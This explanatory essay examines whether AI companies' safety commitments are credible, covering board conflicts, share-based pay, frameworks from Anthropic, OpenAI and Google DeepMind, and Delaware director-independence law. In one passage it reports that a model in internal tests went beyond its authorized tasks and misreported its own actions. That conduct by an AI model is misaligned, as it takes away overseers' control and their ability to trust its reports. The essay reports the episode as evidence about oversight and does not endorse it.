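# Judging whether AI firms' safety commitments are credible when boards are conflicted and pay is in shares

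## Safety commitments, boards and pay at AI firms

A safety commitment is a firm's public promise to limit how it develops or releases AI systems. The firm might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before launch, or to stop work if the risks grow too high. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both published such commitments. Governments enforce only parts of them, so the firm's own executives and directors usually decide whether to keep them. Many of those people own shares or options that gain when the firm's value rises. A commitment is credible if they would probably keep it even when doing so is against their own interests. Corporate governance is the study of who controls companies and whom those people answer to. Researchers in this field have worked on the general problem for decades, and most of the tools for judging an AI firm's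 promise come from their work.

### A launch decision

Suppose an AI firm has a model ready, has promised it to customers and has reserved the computing capacity to run it. One safety test has come back doubtful, and the safety team wants three more weeks to repeat it. The finance chief expects the delay to reduce the quarter's revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a similar case to investors and asks who could insist on the delay, and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected.

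In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which the model went beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes misreported its own actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. OpenAI has not said what the delay cost, so the episode is hard to weigh as evidence of whether its safety commitments are credible.

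The pressure comes mostly from timing. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. A delay can hurt a firm without threatening its survival. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document a US firm files before it sells shares to the public), counts about $131 billion of cash and short-term investments at Anthropic in mid-2026, against roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A firm with that much cash can pay its bills through a three-week delay, but it may still lose ground to rivals, and its shares may lose value as a result.

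At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the launch plan are adequate. Sharma points to one exception: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers already create. The trust's members hold no Anthropic shares and elect a majority of the company's directors.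 The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei; according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, its power lies in choosing and removing the directors above him. Outside that exception, it is less clear who has the last word. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board.

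The people in Anthropic's chain of command have very different amounts of money at stake. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 a share in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei keeps about 237 million shares, options and stock units after selling a small part of his holding. At the offer price these are worth nearly $20 billion, or slightly less after the cost of exercising the options. The trustees have no shares. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and lead independent director, has 9,410, worth about $780,000, although a charitable fund he established has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of the stock.

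### What directors do and what they owe

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and it approves the company's largest decisions. It meets only occasionally and depends on managers for most of what it knows. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors.

Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which is the legal duty that matters most for conflicts of interest. They must act in good faith for the benefit of the company and its shareholders, and must not use their position for private gain. If the company plans to buy a building from one of its directors, for example, that director has a conflict, and the usual remedy is to disclose it and let the other directors vote.

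Owning shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest, and company law tends to treat it as healthy because a director with shares loses money when other shareholders do. This reasoning is weaker when a firm has promised to put something ahead of its share price, because the financial interest a director shares with investors may then conflict with the promise. "Conflicted director" is therefore used broadly here to mean a board member with a financial, professional or personal interest that could conflict with their duty to the firm or its mission.

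"Independent director" is a narrower, formal term for someone who passes a stock exchange's or a court's test of having no disqualifying tie to the firm or its managers. Exchanges normally require independent directors on certain committees, but they exempt controlled companies, which are listed firms where one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

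A board's formal authority can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days after a campaign by Microsoft (the main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. Time noted that the staff held valuable equity in a firm then worth more than $80 billion. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety, so the episode is a poor test of a safety promise. It is better evidence that people with shares can pressure a board into reversing a decision, even when the board has no duty to raise profits.

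### Shares, options and restricted stock units

A share gives its holder a right to money (dividends, and the price when the holder sells) and a right to vote, mainly to elect directors. In the simplest company, every share carries the same amount of both, so whoever owns a tenth of the firm casts a tenth of the votes. A firm can separate the two rights by issuing several classes of share.

Anthropic has five classes of stock. The Class A shares that the public can buy carry a claim on the firm's value and one vote each. The trust's Class T stock has no claim to money and is used mainly to elect the board majority. A single Class F share, which also has no claim to money, gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Google and Amazon hold some Class N shares, which have the economic rights of Class A without the general votes. The fifth class gives employees votes on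 a few special matters. An outsider needs to know both a person's claim to money and their votes to judge how much they would lose from a delayed launch and whether they could do anything about it. A headline such as "founders own 3%" covers only the claim to money.

Executives and staff usually receive their stake as pay. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the firm sets in advance, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is the firm's promise to deliver a whole share once the employee has met conditions such as a period of service. Financial Express lists almost 9.5 million Anthropic shares for Krishna Rao, the finance chief, but he holds fewer than 154,000 outright and the rest are options.

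Bad news affects the value of stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs) differently. For example, a hypothetical option with an exercise price of $60, on a share trading at $83, would yield $23 if exercised today. If a delayed launch cut the share price by a fifth, to $66.40, an RSU would also lose a fifth of its value, but the gain from exercising the option would fall to $6.40, a loss of almost three quarters. If the share price fell below $60, exercising the option would yield no gain, and any further fall would reduce only the value of the RSU. An executive paid mainly in options may therefore lose heavily from a moderate setback but little more from a disaster.

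### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the firm affects and a stated public purpose. This form reduces the risk that shareholders will sue directors who give up large profits for the public's sake. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which makes it harder for a disappointed shareholder to claim surprise.

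A PBC's directors are not required to make the sacrifice. Israel described the form to Time as "a flexibility, not a mandate", and he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected its mission. So the directors may legally keep a costly promise, but their financial reasons to break it are roughly the same as before.

### Who controls the main firms

Founders hold decisive votes on at least some matters at four of the five firms below. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says that the stock market listing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk. The founders of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent, have long held shares that carry extra votes.

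| Firm | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a 26% stake, appoints and removes every director of the commercial company |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, through shares with ten votes each |
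| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, its founders, through shares with ten votes each |

### A condition for credibility

An inequality helps to keep the pieces in order. It is a home-made simplification and does not come from the research literature. A person who decides on a launch keeps the promise if

s × ΔV ≤ q × F + r + m

On the left, s is the share of the firm that the person keeps and ΔV is the value the firm gives up by keeping the promise, so sΔV is what keeping the promise costs that person. On the right, q is the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, F is the penalty the person would bear, and r is the expected loss of reputation. The last term, m, is what the person would give up to keep the promise even if nobody were watching.

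In a hypothetical example, a decision-maker owns 2% of a firm, and keeping a safety promise would cause a delay that lowers the firm's value by $10 billion. The delay would cost that person $200 million. Breaking the promise would carry a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million personal penalty, an expected cost of $5 million, plus expected damage to reputation of $45 million, which is a generous estimate. To accept the delay, the person would still have to value the promise itself at $150 million or more.

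A $10 billion loss would be about two thirds of one per cent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, as reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). A share price can move that much on an ordinary day. Amodei's stake is about 1.3% of the same valuation (the 3.2% in press reports refers to Class A stock alone), so the loss would cost him around $131 million on paper. It would cost Hastings about $5,200 on his own shares, and a trustee nothing. Keeping the promise would therefore cost the executive who decides first far more than it would cost the people who could restrain him. If they fail to do so, the reason is more likely to be a lack of knowledge or unwillingness to act than their own financial interest.

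Even s takes some judgement. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If Amodei counts only the remaining 20% as his own, his $131 million falls to about $26 million. But a donor who cares what his money achieves might feel the loss on the full amount.

The penalty F has to fall on the person, and company fines mostly don't. If a regulator fines the firm X, someone who owns a share s of it bears only s × X. With r and m at zero, the condition becomes s × ΔV ≤ q × s × X, which simplifies to X ≥ ΔV / q. If the chance of punishment q is one in ten and the amount at stake ΔV is $10 billion, the fine would have to be at least $100 billion.

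ΔV can also be negative. If a rushed release would bring lawsuits and lost customers, caution protects the firm's value, and the firm has enough financial reason to keep its promise without other safeguards. The promise is harder to trust when the firm would take the profit from a rushed release and outsiders would bear most of the risk.

Outsiders can see some of these terms better than others. Listed firms must disclose what their directors and top executives own, so s is often public. OpenAI has ruled out a listing in 2026 and publishes no comparable filing. Statutes, contracts and past cases give a partial view of q and F. In November 2026, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental AI systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations.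 The suit is some evidence that a state will act, but so far it gives no evidence of what any individual would pay. Outsiders can only estimate ΔV, which managers know more about than anyone else. Filings don't report r or m. Outsiders have to infer both from what people did when a promise became expensive to keep, because people who don't care about a promise still have good reason to say they do.

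## How to read a safety commitment

Press summaries of a safety commitment usually report the promise but leave out its conditions, so judging a commitment starts with reading the document itself. Six questions, asked in order, cover most of what matters. What does the firm promise to do? What event triggers the promise? Who decides whether that event has happened? Who can amend or waive the promise, and how much notice must they give? What exceptions are there, especially for competitors' actions? What happens if the firm breaks the promise?

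*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea of such frameworks to METR itself in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three firms to adopt one.

### The act and its trigger

The verb is the quickest guide to what a firm has promised. A firm that writes "we will delay" has promised something outsiders could in principle observe, while one that writes "we will strive" has promised only to try. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) contains both. For each dangerous capability, a table lists the company's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

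The columns differ widely at the threshold for automated research, where AI does much of the work of building better AI. The industry column calls for a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and controls that also bind the chief executive. Anthropic promises in its own column to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, test systematically how its models behave, and publish reports on the results.

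Anthropic also sets goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A soft goal can still be easier to check than a firm-sounding promise. One goal, due by January 2027, was for Anthropic to match or beat every participant in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws) at getting past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, based on the company's own comparison.

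OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sounds firmer. It covers three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities, and its key commitment is that OpenAI will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents version 2 as tightening what those words require. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, a reader can't check whether OpenAI has reduced the risk sufficiently.

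In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, covering its legal duties in California and the European Union, but still called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI describes the framework as including practices beyond what the law requires, so it matters which document contains a given promise.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is built around capability levels that call for extra safeguards. On its *Frontier Safety* web page, the company commits to prepare plans for reducing severe risks when a model reaches such a level, and to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". Unless a law requires outside involvement, Google decides when it is appropriate.

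A threshold works as a trigger only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

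Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, or a ninefold gain. The firm would therefore need roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

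At all three firms, insiders decide first, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they usually include the chief executive. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Events at Anthropic in late 2026 show how much depends on who does the judging. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to an unredacted version, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe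 from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and points out that redactions hide some of the forecasts outsiders would need to check the decision.

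Anthropic had also revised the definition twice that year, on 2 April and 8 July. The July revision made clear that the threshold doesn't count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is sensible enough. But Anthropic defined the threshold, revised the definition a week before the date METR examined, and decided whether the threshold had been reached. An outsider without the data can't tell whether the revision improved the definition or just made it more convenient for the company.

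The finding does not stop anything by itself. If Anthropic judges that a model has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model. Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, so the November finding may not have required even that review.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
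| Version and date | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Decisive words | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (on industry-wide recommendations) | "sufficiently minimize" | "where required or appropriate" (on outside parties) |
| Trigger | Thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | Capability in three tracked areas | Capability levels |
| Who decides first | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a stand-in | Google, by internal judgment |
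| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a much plainer promise. In its notes on the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it summarized the promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, was the last to include it. Under that version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had put in place a required set of protections, called ASL-3, and repeated its assessment. If it could not install the protections immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic decided what was acceptable, so the old pledge also left room for judgment. The company says the pledge applied regardless of what other developers did.

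Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with the three-column table (thresholds, company plans and industry recommendations), the Roadmap, risk reports every three to six months, and a short appendix of promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful firm could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

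Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. The commentator thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for governments and rival labs to trust the next promise. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance. In a follow-up post, thezvi calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

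In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a firm won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

GovAI and thezvi disagree about blame, but both think Anthropic probably would not have kept the old pledge under pressure. If they are right, the pledge was not credible in 2024 either, and people who relied on its plain wording were mistaken. The same doubt applies to any firm whose strict promise has never been hard to keep.

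### Clauses about competitors

The Indian Express summarised the new policy as allowing Anthropic to go on developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The actual wording is looser. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- It has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
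- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' protections or wait until it can.

So even before any rival has released anything, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it lacks clear evidence of a lead and one serious competitor has weak protections. In such cases, the company writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

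These promises apply in situations where Anthropic would lose relatively little by keeping them, since a firm loses less by waiting when it has a clear lead or when its rivals are under similar restraint. That makes Anthropic more likely to keep them, but keeping them would be weak evidence of what it would do in a close race.

OpenAI's requirements apply by default, but it may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). On paper, this clause is stronger than Anthropic's because OpenAI needs a reason to loosen its safeguards, whereas Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals before it has to delay.

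But much depends on how OpenAI would measure overall risk. Once a careless rival's model is on the market, a second model with similar weaknesses may appear to add little risk. OpenAI's managers would make that estimate while losing customers to the rival.

### Amendments and breaches

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, four of them in the five months after version 3.0. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another version to preserve human control over the development of its models. Google DeepMind has issued four versions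 since May 2024. OpenAI called its first framework "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023) and replaced it after 16 months.

A firm can also soften a promise through interpretation, without amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

If staff report a possible breach of Anthropic's safety policy, the company must investigate, correct any breach it confirms and update the board every quarter. It must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may tell the public. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The policy sets no penalty for any individual. The penalty F in the previous section's inequality is therefore close to zero unless a court or regulator imposes one.

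The power to amend weakens a promise further, because a person who finds it too expensive can get it changed instead of breaking it. Let *a* be what an open amendment would cost that person in reputation and conscience. The inequality then becomes

s × ΔV ≤ the smaller of (q × F + r + m) and a

Suppose again that someone owns 2% of a firm, so a $10 billion fall in its value costs them $200 million. If breaking the promise would also cost the owner $200 million in all, that is just enough to protect it when the delay costs the firm $10 billion. But if amending the promise would cost the owner only $20 million, the promise is safe only while the delay costs the firm less than $1 billion. A long notice period can raise the cost of amending, *a*, because it gives staff, customers and regulators time to object. A published comparison of old and new wording, which Anthropic provides for its policy,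 can also raise it.

There is a serious case for keeping promises flexible. Anthropic's first policy required a full evaluation at least every three months. The company found that this led teams to test often rather than improve their tests, so it changed the requirement to every six months or a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It also downgraded an early threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify the stricter protections. Holding a firm to rules like these could waste effort that would otherwise reduce risk, and a firm that expects a rule to become outdated may ignore it.

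A commitment's amendment history helps show whether a firm changed its rules because it learned something or because it wanted to escape them. If the firm is learning, its changes should tighten the rules at least some of the time. Anthropic's record is mixed. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but version 3.4 guaranteed an unredacted risk report to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. Loosening a rule just before it would delay a launch also deserves more suspicion than loosening it years ahead. Version 3.0 falls somewhere between, since Anthropic acted before the race it feared had arrived but when it could see one coming.

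Amodei does not think voluntary promises are enough. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports his view that the industry needs legally enforceable standards.

### Promises in a charter or contract

A promise is harder to rewrite when someone outside management must agree to the change. Both parties to a contract normally have to consent to new terms, and either can sue over a breach. Anthropic's policy contains a small example, a commitment not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop employees from raising safety concerns. Once a signed agreement includes that exception, the employee can rely on it in court even if Anthropic later rewrites its policy. OpenAI also made promises to an outside party in its memorandum with California's attorney general.

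Changing a company's charter, its founding legal document, usually requires a shareholder vote. Stokel-Walker reports that changing Anthropic's governance structure would need substantial agreement from several parties, while the board alone can approve a new scaling policy. But a charter mostly settles who holds power and leaves open how they will use it. Even that protection is limited, since thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

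Testing methods change too fast to be fixed in a charter, but a firm could use its charter to set rules for changing them, such as a minimum notice period or a trust veto over weaker safeguards.

### A completed checklist

Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is among the firmest in its current policy. The answers below come from version 3.4 of that policy.

| Question | Answer | Main weakness |
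|---|---|---|
| What act? | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | No fixed standard for a strong argument |
| What trigger? | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Evidence about rivals' unreleased models is scarce |
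| Who decides? | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on risks that other developers create anyway | Outside reviewers can disagree in public but cannot overrule them |
| Who can amend it? | The board, after consulting the trust | Notice can be zero days |
| What exceptions? | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | A rival's progress can end it, however dangerous the model |
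| What follows a breach? | Internal investigation, correction and reports to the board | No set penalty and no duty to tell the public |

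## Testing directors for conflicts of interest

Safety commitments leave a lot to judgment, such as whether a safety argument is strong enough or whether a rival has caught up. The board is supposed to check the chief executive's judgment, so an outsider needs to know how free the directors are to disagree. That takes five steps:

1. List each director's holdings, employers, investments and personal ties.
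2. Apply the stock exchange's independence rules.
3. Apply the wider test used by courts in Delaware, the legal home of both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company.
4. Find out who appointed the director and who can remove them.
5. Check recusals. A person with a conflict recuses themselves by stepping aside from a decision, but they may still influence it informally.

### Building the list

Listed US firms must disclose how many of their shares each director owns, along with the director's recent jobs and seats on other listed companies' boards. They don't have to publish a director's private investments. They must disclose a transaction above $120,000 if a director has a material interest in it, but federal rules generally exclude an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company.

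An OpenAI director could have held a very large stake in Cerebras, a chipmaker that supplies OpenAI, without appearing in the shareholder table in Cerebras's prospectus. When Cerebras sold shares to the public in May 2026 at $185 each, the table named only its own directors, its top executives and anyone holding more than 5%. At that price, 5% of the shares that existed before the sale was worth about $1.7 billion. Several OpenAI leaders are named instead in a list of early investors on Cerebras's website, according to *OpenAI’s cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*. Court exhibits can also reveal such stakes, but usually only after somebody has sued.

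### The stock exchange's tests

Nasdaq requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent. Its definition includes several fixed tests, and a director who fails any of them can't count as independent. The main ones, as set out in Securities Lawyer 101's *Nasdaq Director Independence Standards Rule 5605* (2026) and Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?*, are:

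- **Employment:** the company employs the director now or did so within the past three years.
- **Family:** a family member has been an executive officer of the company within the past three years. Siblings and in-laws count.
- **Pay:** the director or a family member accepted more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years. Fees for serving on the board don't count.
- **Business:** the director is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that trades with the company, and payments in a year exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.

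The business test is weaker when the company receiving the payments is large. Suppose a director runs a small software firm that buys services from an AI company with $20 billion in revenue. The small firm could pay the AI company up to $1 billion a year without the director failing the test, even if losing those services would ruin it.

To count as independent, a director must pass the fixed tests, and the board must also decide each year that the director has no other relationship that would interfere with independent judgment, as Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains. This means directors are judging one another. Share ownership alone doesn't rule out independence under the Nasdaq rules (LawCast's *Nasdaq Board Independence Standards*, 2019), so a director with a billion dollars of stock could still pass.

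Nasdaq doesn't require controlled companies, where one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, to have a majority-independent board or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. They still need an independent audit committee to oversee their accounts. The usual argument for the exemption is that a controlling owner has the power and the financial reason to supervise managers. That is a reasonable argument about profit, but the exemption also allows fewer outsiders on the board of a firm whose controlling owner may be the person a safety promise is meant to restrain.

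Anthropic is listing on Nasdaq and qualifies for the exemption. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, and Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that it is expected to list by early 2027. OpenAI would probably be a controlled company too, because the OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director. Outsiders can still apply the tests to OpenAI's directors, although nobody has to publish the answers.

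### The wider test in Delaware courts

Delaware judges have traditionally looked at the whole relationship, including ties that aren't financial. They ask whether a director has a personal interest in a decision, and whether the director is so close or indebted to someone with an interest in it that the director's judgment would suffer.

In the Oracle litigation of 2003, the company had asked two Stanford professors to investigate insider-trading claims against other directors. One of those directors also taught at Stanford, and others were donors or possible donors to the university. The professors had no financial reason to protect anyone, but the court refused to treat them as independent, because accusing a colleague or a benefactor of serious misconduct is hard for most people.

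In Beam v. Stewart (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that ordinary friendship, such as moving in the same social circles as Martha Stewart, did not by itself make her company's directors dependent on her. The court reached the opposite result in two later cases involving closer ties. In Sandys v. Pincus (2016), a director and her husband co-owned a private plane with the company's controlling shareholder. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a director owed much of his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him.

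These cases suggest that an outsider could ask what a director would lose in money, friendships or standing by voting against the chief executive. This will give a less certain answer than checking the director against a Nasdaq threshold.

### Tesla's directors in court

The litigation over Elon Musk's 2018 pay award at Tesla is the best-known recent use of the wider test. The award, worth up to $55.8 billion, gave Musk options to buy about 12% of Tesla's shares, in twelve equal parts that depended on the company's market value and business results. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued, arguing that Musk had in effect set his own pay.

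Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed in January 2024 and cancelled the award. Musk owned about 22% of Tesla at the time, but she found that he controlled this particular transaction. Much of her opinion in Tornetta v. Musk concerns the people who were supposed to bargain with him:

- Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had known Musk for more than a decade and had invested in his companies.
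- Antonio Gracias, another member of the committee, had business ties to Musk going back some twenty years and had gone on holiday with his family.
- Robyn Denholm, also on the committee, had earned most of her wealth as a Tesla director.
- Todd Maron, the general counsel, was a main go-between in the talks and had once been Musk's divorce lawyer.

Musk and his brother Kimbal, also a director, had recused themselves from the board's vote. McCormick focused on the preceding months, when Musk proposed the main terms and largely controlled the timing, and the committee barely bargained. About 73% of the shares voted by other investors had supported the award. She gave the shareholder vote little weight because Tesla had described the committee's members as independent without telling shareholders about their ties to Musk.

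In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award. It held that cancelling the whole package was the wrong remedy because it would have left him with nothing for six years of work, and it awarded Tornetta one dollar in nominal damages. The justices disagreed about whether the directors had breached their duties and did not settle the question. The case shows how closely a court can examine directors' ties, but also that a shareholder can persuade a trial judge and still fail to undo the transaction.

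### The 2025 change to Delaware law

Delaware made this kind of challenge harder in March 2025, after several companies had moved their legal homes elsewhere or threatened to. Under Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), if a listed company's board decides that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction they are not a party to. If the transaction involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also find that the director is independent of that shareholder.

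A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The fact that an interested person nominated the director is not enough on its own.

The law also narrowed the definition of control. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the power to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only if they have both managerial authority and at least a third of the votes. Musk's 22% of Tesla would have been too small. For most deals with a controlling shareholder, approval by a committee of disinterested directors can now be enough to protect the deal in court.

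SB 21's presumption puts much more weight on the exchange's tests, which ignore most friendships. The law's supporters wanted predictable rules, and they have a point, because a company can check a Nasdaq threshold in advance, while nobody can know how a judge will view a shared holiday. SB 21 also limited the internal documents that shareholders can demand, which makes ties of the kind found at Tesla harder to prove. The presumption will cover Anthropic's directors once its shares are listed, and OpenAI's if it lists. An outsider judging a safety commitment can still apply the older, wider test.

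### What research says about independent directors

In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) studied social ties between directors and chief executives at about 100 of the largest US companies between 1996 and 2005. They looked for ties such as a shared university, military service, home region or acquaintance. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were also socially independent. Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them after poor results.

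Those results are correlations. A weak board might appoint a chief executive's friends as directors, or a powerful chief executive might secure both friendly directors and high pay. Friendly boards may also have an advantage. In a theoretical paper, Adams and Ferreira (2007) suggest that a chief executive may share less information with a board that monitors closely, which leaves the board less able to advise. This matters for safety because directors depend on managers to tell them about bad test results.

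The timing of a director's appointment is another clue. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) found that, on average, nearly half the directors at large US companies from 1996 to 2010 had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, the chief executive's pay went up and boards became less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance. The share of independent directors appointed before the chief executive took office predicted tough monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors did.

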